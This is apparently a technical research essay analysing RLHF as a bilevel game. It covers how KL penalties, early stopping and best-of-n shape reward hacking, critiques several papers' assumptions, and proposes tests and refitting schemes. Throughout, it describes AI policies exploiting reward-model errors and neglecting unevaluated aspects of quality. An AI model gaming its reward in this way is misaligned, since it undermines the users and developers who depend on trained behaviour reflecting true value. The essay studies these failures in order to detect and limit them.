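A KL penalty makes exploits rare, which protects users but also leaves few exploits in the data that could correct the reward model. Suppose each refit of reward model A, from the original three-answer example, removes a fraction of the exploit's scoring error equal to the exploit's share of the policy's answers. Assume also that the policy reaches its new maximiser π* before the next refit.

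| 1/β | Exploits before the first refit | Exploit's score after one refit | Exploit's score after ten refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.98 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 12% | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.24 | 0.24 |

At 1/β = 5, the policy gives so many exploits that one refit puts their score well below a good answer's. At 1/β = 3, the correction slows because each fall in the exploits' score leaves fewer of them in the next batch of data. After ten refits, only 1.1% of answers are exploits and the average true value has risen from 0.48 to 0.67, but the reward model still scores the exploit 0.16 points above a good answer.

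That lead matters once the penalty is relaxed. Exploits would make up 20% of the policy's answers at 1/β = 20 and 55% at 1/β = 30. Resetting the reference policy would have a similar effect. The ten refits have not changed the results of best-of-n, because the ranking is the same. Best-of-1,000 from the original reference policy would still return an exploit 63% of the time.

This is an inference from the formula for π* and an assumed refitting rule, not an experimental finding. Juneja and colleagues did not remove or vary the KL penalty on its own, and Gauthier and colleagues' Llama experiment limited the policy with best-of-8 and few updates instead of a KL penalty. Real reward models also generalise, so correcting one exploit may lower the scores of similar exploits that nobody has seen.

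The adversarially trained reward model repeatedly accepted solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator struggled to produce such errors, which would fit the broader idea that errors missing from the data go uncorrected. They suggest that the generator's size may be the cause. The KL penalty is a less likely cause, because at a coefficient of 0.01 a fully trained generator would come close to full best response.

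If the inference is right, developers should collect some of the retraining data from a separate, weakly penalised policy that they do not release. They could test the inference by running the loop at several values of β, training a new policy without a penalty on each final reward model, and comparing how often these policies produce exploits.

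## Which results proved under full best response still apply

Whether a theorem about a best-responding follower applies to a trained language model depends on what its proof assumes about the follower's behaviour. In some theorems the follower already maximises a penalised objective, so "best response" means the soft response π*. Other proofs assume the follower chooses the top-scored answer, and their conclusions can fail for any real policy.

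### When the follower's objective already includes the penalty

*Bilevel optimisation* nests one optimisation problem inside another. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) treats RLHF as a bilevel problem. The leader chooses the reward model that best predicts people's comparisons of the policy's answers, and the follower maximises the resulting score minus a penalty. With one answer per prompt and a KL penalty, the follower's solution is π*. The proofs do not require the policy to give only the top-scored answer.

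Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, use the formula for π* to remove the inner problem. In the reward model's prediction loss, they replace each score r(y) with β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Z cancels, because a predicted preference depends only on the difference between two scores, and the policy is all that remains to optimise:

maximise E[ln σ(β ln(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β ln(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))]

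Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and y_w and y_l are the preferred and rejected answers in a pair drawn from π. The substitution avoids the second derivatives that bilevel methods usually need, which are impractical to compute for models with billions of parameters.

This reduction works only because the response is soft. Under full best response, many reward models lead to the same policy, so the scores cannot be recovered from the policy.

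However, the leader in these papers minimises a prediction loss, which does not necessarily maximise true value. Preferences between two equally good answers can't be predicted better than chance, so a policy that always gives good answers has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, the highest possible with accurate scores. In the three-answer example at β = 1, accurate scores give a loss of 0.654. Overstating the good answer's score by 0.2 points reduces the loss to 0.651, because the policy then produces more pairs of unequal quality. Even an exact solution to the bilevel problem can therefore distort the scores.

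The single objective can also be hard to maximise. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, analyse it for policies with fixed features, such as a language model in which only the last layer is trained. They guarantee that the objective is strongly concave, with a single maximum that gradient steps approach steadily, but the guarantee holds only while β times the distance the parameters have moved is below 0.174. Within that region, the implied scores of two answers can differ by at most 0.35 points, so the predicted preference for the higher-scoring answer is at most 59%. The one-point gap between good and ordinary answers in the example is well above that limit.

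To extend the guarantee, Wu and colleagues add a penalty on the forward divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), although they call it the reverse divergence. Their printed condition for the minimum size of this penalty probably contains a sign error. With everything else fixed, the required penalty eventually shrinks as the region grows, even though, by their first theorem, distance from the starting point causes the problem.

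### What early stopping changes

These proofs assume that the follower reaches π*, so they don't cover a policy that stops short of it. The effect on SAIL is mild because SAIL defines the scores from the policy. Even a half-trained policy is therefore an exact response to its own implied scores, and stopping early only makes those scores predict people's comparisons less well.

If a developer instead trains a separate reward model and then optimises a policy against it, stopping early can make SAIL's substitution underestimate the gaps between scores. For example, if β is 0.2 and idealised mirror descent stops at step 50, the response strength is 3.14 instead of 5, and the substitution would make every gap 37% too small. A one-point lead would look like 0.63 points, and the predicted preference would fall from 73% to 65%.

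Shen and colleagues bound how far an imperfect follower's policy can be from the exact response. If a policy falls ε short of the best penalised objective, the Euclidean distance between its probabilities and those of the exact response is at most √(ε/β). If the leader's payoff changes by at most L per unit of distance, the error in that payoff is at most L√(ε/β). They also bound the change in the leader's optimal value, but that bound assumes the leader picks her favourite among the near-best policies. The distance bound is more useful because it covers every near-best policy.

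In the example above, the policy at step 50 is only 0.13 points short of the best penalised objective. Its true value is 0.47, while that of the fully trained policy is −0.19, a difference of 0.66. The bound allows a difference of up to 1.13, so it holds but is loose. It also loosens quickly as β shrinks. To guarantee a true value within 0.1 of the exact response's, the shortfall would have to be below 0.001 points at β = 0.2 and below five millionths of a point at β = 0.001. With the small coefficients in current use, a result about the exact response may therefore imply almost nothing about a policy whose penalised objective is close to the best.

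Some algorithms still work when the follower is only partly trained during the leader's search for a good design. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025) prove in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* that one of their methods converges with a fixed number of follower steps per leader update, regardless of the accuracy required. The follower continues from its previous policy after each update, so it can catch up as the leader's changes become smaller. The result requires a finite problem with known dynamics and a bonus for randomness. It does not cover a designer who fixes a reward model and then releases a partly trained policy.

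### Experiments with suboptimal followers

Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, tested imperfect followers directly, though not with language models. Their leader sets the insulation and airflow in a building with eight zones. The follower controls the heating and cooling and has its own priorities. The leader is not given the follower's reward, so it estimates that reward from the follower's behaviour, assuming that the follower maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness.

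There were two kinds of suboptimal follower. The myopic one stopped its planning calculation after 12 to 30 iterations, and the under-reactive one made every correction 5% to 35% too small.

| Follower | Leader's return when estimating the reward |
|---|---|
| Optimal | −129.6 |
| Myopic, 30 iterations | −127.6 |
| Myopic, 12 iterations | −127.9 |
| Under-reactive by 5% | −123.3 |
| Under-reactive by 35% | −99.7 |

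Stopping the calculation early made little difference, but it also barely changed the follower's behaviour. With 12 iterations, the follower's total variation distance from the exact response (the largest difference in the probability of any event) began at 0.34 but averaged 0.04 over training. The under-reactive follower is a better test because its distance from the exact response stayed between 0.15 and 0.66.

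A leader that knew the follower's true reward but assumed an exact best response earned only about −152 to −154 against under-reactive followers. This leader also did badly against an optimal follower, because its very large gradients trapped it in a poor solution. Rescaling part of its gradient raised its return to only −154.2, compared with −129.6 for the leader that estimated the reward. The experiment therefore does not isolate how much the assumption of an exact response lowered the return. Each setting with a suboptimal follower also had only three runs.

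When a leader fits its model to observed behaviour, its estimate of the reward includes some of the follower's softness, because behaviour depends only on the ratio r/β. In RLHF the designer already knows r, so she can estimate the response strength from behaviour.

*A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (Wang, 2026) leaves open how an imperfect follower affects the leader's payoff. The leader is a controller that sets a quality target and a cost subsidy for a language model agent. The follower is the agent's executor, which decides how much context to keep, how detailed its prompts should be and how much to use tools. The paper defines an approximate equilibrium in which both players are close to optimal, but it evaluates the leader's policy as if the follower best-responded exactly. Wang states that the leader's actual payoff can differ and that bounding the difference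 would take a further argument.

For a single decision, the paper's other assumptions limit how much an inexact response can change the leader's payoff. Suppose that the follower's payoff is strongly concave with curvature at least μ, and that the leader's payoff changes by at most L per unit change in the follower's action. If the follower's payoff is within ε of its best, its action is at most √(2ε/μ) from its exact response, so the leader's payoff changes by at most L√(2ε/μ). With μ = L = 1, a follower 0.02 below its best could change the leader's payoff by 0.2. Wang has not verified strong concavity for the learned executor, so this bound is established only for the paper's theoretical model.

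The practical result does not depend on the equilibrium theory. Over 300 turns with a real language model, the selected controller used 17.4% fewer tokens than a conservative baseline, with no statistically significant difference in quality.

### Hackability depends on the policies allowed

Skalse and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so hackability depends on which policies are considered. They prove that, over all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

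The example shows why this standard is so strict. Model C, which scores good answers 1 and everything else 0, leads to good outcomes at every response strength, yet it is hackable. A policy that gives good answers half the time and exploits the other half scores 0.5 under C but has a true value of 0, while a policy that gives 40% good answers and 60% ordinary ones scores 0.4 and has a true value of 0.4. No optimiser of C would choose the first policy, but the definition still counts C's misranking of the two.

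| Policies allowed | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| All stochastic policies | Hackable | Hackable |
| All policies within 0.01 nats of the reference | Hackable | Hackable |
| Always ordinary, always good or always exploit | Hackable | Not hackable |
| KL-penalised policies, any β | Hackable | Not hackable |
| KL-penalised policies, 1/β up to 2.8 | Not hackable | Not hackable |
| Best-of-n, any n | Hackable | Not hackable |
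| Best-of-n, n up to 38 | Not hackable | Not hackable |

A limit on KL divergence does not by itself prevent hackability. However small the limit, a policy can move a little probability from good answers to exploits, which raises A's score and lowers the true value. But A may not be hackable if we consider only the policies an optimiser would produce, because A's score and the true value rise together until the response becomes too strong.

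The definition also does not measure the size of the loss. Within 0.01 nats of the reference policy, the true value can fall by at most 0.14, while a full best response to A lowers it by about 1.1, but both cases count as hackable.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) calls a reward function misspecified if its optimal policy does worse on the true reward than the best possible policy. This definition depends on full best response. Under it, A is misspecified and C is not, which is more informative than calling both hackable. But the cautious model B is not misspecified either, even though it leads to a lower true value than A under some KL penalties.

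Using the optimal policy makes sense in their repair method. In each round, the method fully optimises a policy for the current reward function, collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, and learns a correction to the reward that mainly lowers scores that were too high. A full best response to A would show people the exploit in every comparison, whereas a KL penalty can leave retraining with too few examples of it. Here the designer controls the optimiser and need not release the policy, so she can produce at least an approximate full best response and use it to find errors.

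### Reward hacking under finite evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, claim that any optimised agent will neglect whatever its evaluation leaves out. Their model divides quality into N aspects, of which the evaluation covers only K. The agent spreads a fixed budget of effort over the aspects, with diminishing returns in each. The user gives aspect i a weight w_i, and the evaluation gives each covered aspect a weight r_i. The agent then acts as if the weights were

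- λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i for a covered aspect
- (1 − λ)w_i for an uncovered one

where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives behaviour in place of the user's own priorities.

According to the paper's Proposition 1, the agent puts less effort into uncovered aspects than the user would want, divides its effort differently from the ideal, and produces lower total quality as a result. The paper derives this from axioms it presents as undeniable, one of which requires only that the agent respond positively to the evaluation. But the proof also assumes that the agent exactly maximises the weighted objective.

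A small example shows that a positive response is not enough. Suppose there are two aspects, and quality in each is the square root of effort. The user weights both equally, but the evaluation covers only the first. Let λ be 0.5 and all the original weights be 1. Before training, the agent puts 20% of its effort into the covered aspect.

| Stage of training | Effort on covered aspect | Effort on uncovered aspect | Total quality |
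|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 80% | 1.342 |
| Partly trained | 40% | 60% | 1.407 |
| Further trained | 50% | 50% | 1.414 |
| Exact maximiser | 80% | 20% | 1.342 |

Training moves effort towards the covered aspect at every stage, as the axiom requires. But the agent at 40% still puts more effort than ideal into the uncovered aspect, and the agent at 50% matches the ideal exactly. All three parts of the proposition fail at that point. Total quality rises and then falls, much as true value does in RLHF as the response strengthens.

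The direction of the pressure stays the same. If this agent starts at the ideal division of effort, any change that improves its weighted objective must move effort away from the uncovered aspect. The loss may be small, though. In this example, the exact maximiser loses 0.14% of the ideal total quality at λ = 0.1 and 5% at λ = 0.5.

Wang and Huang also offer an index, D_i, for predicting which aspects an agent will overdo. It is the agent's weight on an aspect divided by the user's. Their corollary says that the agent puts too much effort into a covered aspect when D_i is above 1 and too little when it is below 1. The proof does not support that threshold. The conditions for an exact maximum give a threshold of μ*/μ^FB, where μ* is the value to the agent of a little extra effort budget and μ^FB is its value to the user. Lowering the evaluation's weight in the example to 0.5 gives the covered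 aspect a D_i of 0.75, but the agent still puts 69% of its effort there, compared with the ideal 50%, because effort withdrawn from uncovered aspects moves to covered ones.

Proposition 2 concerns agents with many tools. It assumes that each tool adds an aspect of quality and that a fixed share of tool pairs each add another, so the number of aspects grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, the share of aspects it covers approaches zero. Suppose every pair adds an aspect and developers can check two aspects per tool. They can cover 20 of 55 aspects with 10 tools, but only 200 of 5,050 with 100 tools.

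This part follows from counting and holds for any agent, however well trained. The claim that exploitation must grow as coverage shrinks has less support. The proof relies on Proposition 1 to show that distortion increases with the uncovered share, but Proposition 1 only compares one agent with the ideal. If the new aspects matter little to users, the loss may barely change.

### What fails for a soft response

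A follower that fully best-responds can always choose a single answer, and many proofs therefore consider one follower response at a time. A KL-penalised policy always gives some probability to more than one answer. With Model C, full best response produces no exploits, but a KL-penalised policy at 1/β = 3 still produces an exploit in about one answer in 2,900, which matters if a single exploit could do serious harm.

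The result that rescaling the scores leaves the policy unchanged also fails under a KL penalty, although it holds for best-of-n. A theorem that treats two reward models as equivalent because one is a positive multiple of the other therefore can't be used to predict how a policy will behave at a fixed β. Kusaka and colleagues show that, in problems with several steps, some reward changes that leave the follower's policy the same still bias the leader's estimate of how that policy would respond to a new design.

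Followers do not always break ties in the leader's favour, but the theorems that assume they do may not need the assumption. Wang uses it to prove that a best leader commitment exists, and justifies it by noting that a trained follower returns a definite action, but that action need not be the one the leader would prefer. If a penalty makes the follower's response unique and continuous, a best commitment exists without any rule for ties.

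The ranking of reward models under full best response may reverse under a soft response, as it did for A and B. The table lists what the main results assume about the policy.

| Result | What the proof requires | With a KL penalty, fully trained | When training stops early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues: scores recovered from the policy | The exact response π* | Holds | Underestimates a separate reward model's scores in mirror descent |
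| Shen and colleagues: unique response and distance bound | A penalty above zero | Holds | Holds, but is weak at small β |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues: test for misspecification | Full best response | Can mislead | Can mislead |
| Wang and Huang: neglect of uncovered aspects | Exact maximisation of weighted quality | Not covered by the proof | Can fail |
| Wang and Huang: falling share of aspects covered | Nothing about the agent | Holds | Holds |
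| Indifference to the scale of the scores | Full best response or a response to rank | Fails | Fails |

### A regression test for a trained policy

A developer can check whether her policy behaves like π*. The formula for π* gives

ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y)/β − ln Z

so for any one prompt, a plot of the log-ratio on the left against the score should be a straight line with slope 1/β. She needs the total log-probability of each complete answer under both models, and the score exactly as training used it, after any normalisation.

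The intercept, −ln Z, differs between prompts, so a single line fitted to all the data could be misleading. Subtracting each prompt's average from both quantities removes the intercept. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) use the same cancellation in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* to train a policy on ranked lists of answers.

The table shows the log-ratios for several policies in the three-answer example.

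| Policy | Ordinary, score 0 | Good, score 1 | Exploit, score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, 1/β = 3 | −1.19 | 1.81 | 4.81 |
| KL penalty, 1/β = 5, stopped at step 50 | −1.32 | 1.83 | 4.97 |
| Best-of-64 | −6.64 | 2.25 | 4.13 |
| Ordinary gradient steps, average score 0.85 | −1.8 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

The first two policies give straight lines. The second has a slope of 3.14 instead of 5, so mirror descent has reached 63% of its final strength. A developer can't tell from a straight line alone whether a penalty or early stopping produced the slope, but one who knows β can compare the slope with the one β implies. The line for best-of-64 bends because no answer can become more than 64 times as likely as before. With ordinary gradient steps, the exploit lies far below the line through the other answers because training has hardly reinforced it yet.

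A good overall fit is weak evidence about exploits, because a sample of 1,000 answers from the reference policy may well contain none, and the other two kinds of answer always lie on some straight line. For the gradient-trained policy, that line has a slope of about 3.9. Extending it to a score of 2 gives a predicted exploit share of 30%, but the actual share is about 0.1%.

The developer can test an exploit even if the policy never produces it. She can write exploits herself or collect them from a weakly penalised policy, then compute how likely each model is to give them. Answers with the same score should have the same log-ratio, even if they are written differently. A wide spread in their log-ratios would indicate that the policy has dropped some kinds of good answer, as in the collapse that Huang and colleagues observed.

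The test is circular for SAIL and direct preference optimisation if the developer uses the scores that the policy implies. Those scores lie on the line by definition, so she needs scores from a separate reward model.

The published evidence for language models is indirect and mostly unfavourable to the KL model. A policy that fits the model has the highest average score possible at its KL divergence, but Gao and colleagues' PPO runs scored well below that. In the building experiment, the rewards that Kusaka and colleagues inferred from under-reactive followers had correlations of 0.70 to 0.82 with the true rewards, so the soft-response model recovered much of the reward even when the follower did not fit it exactly. However, the correlations provide little evidence about rarely visited choices, because they give more weight to choices the estimated follower makes often.

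### Full best response as a safety margin

A designer may still want to assume full best response as a precaution. Her reward model can be reused after the training run she built it for, and later developers may use a smaller β, train for longer or reset the reference policy. They may also combine methods that don't look dangerous on their own. At 1/β = 2, the policy trained on A gives exploits 3% of the time. If a developer then draws 16 answers from that policy for each prompt and returns the highest-scoring one, the share rises to 41%. The assumption may also be a reasonable forecast for reasoning models trained with a very small β, since long runs may bring them close to full best response.

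When the response is actually weak, the precaution makes the reward model more conservative than it needs to be. At 1/β = 3, choosing B over A loses more than half of the true value.

Assuming full best response can also underestimate exploitation. Suppose the reference policy gives ordinary answers 80% of the time and good answers and exploits 10% each, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 0.9 respectively. A full best responder gives only good answers, so the worst-case exploitation loss is zero. But at 1/β = 3, the policy gives exploits 35% of the time, and its exploitation loss is 0.69. An analysis of the top-scored answer alone will miss common exploits that score almost as well as good answers.

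A designer can guard against both errors by estimating the true value at several response strengths, from the planned setting up to full best response. If a reward model does well at the planned strength but fails at a higher one, she can still use it, provided she records the limit and later developers keep to it.
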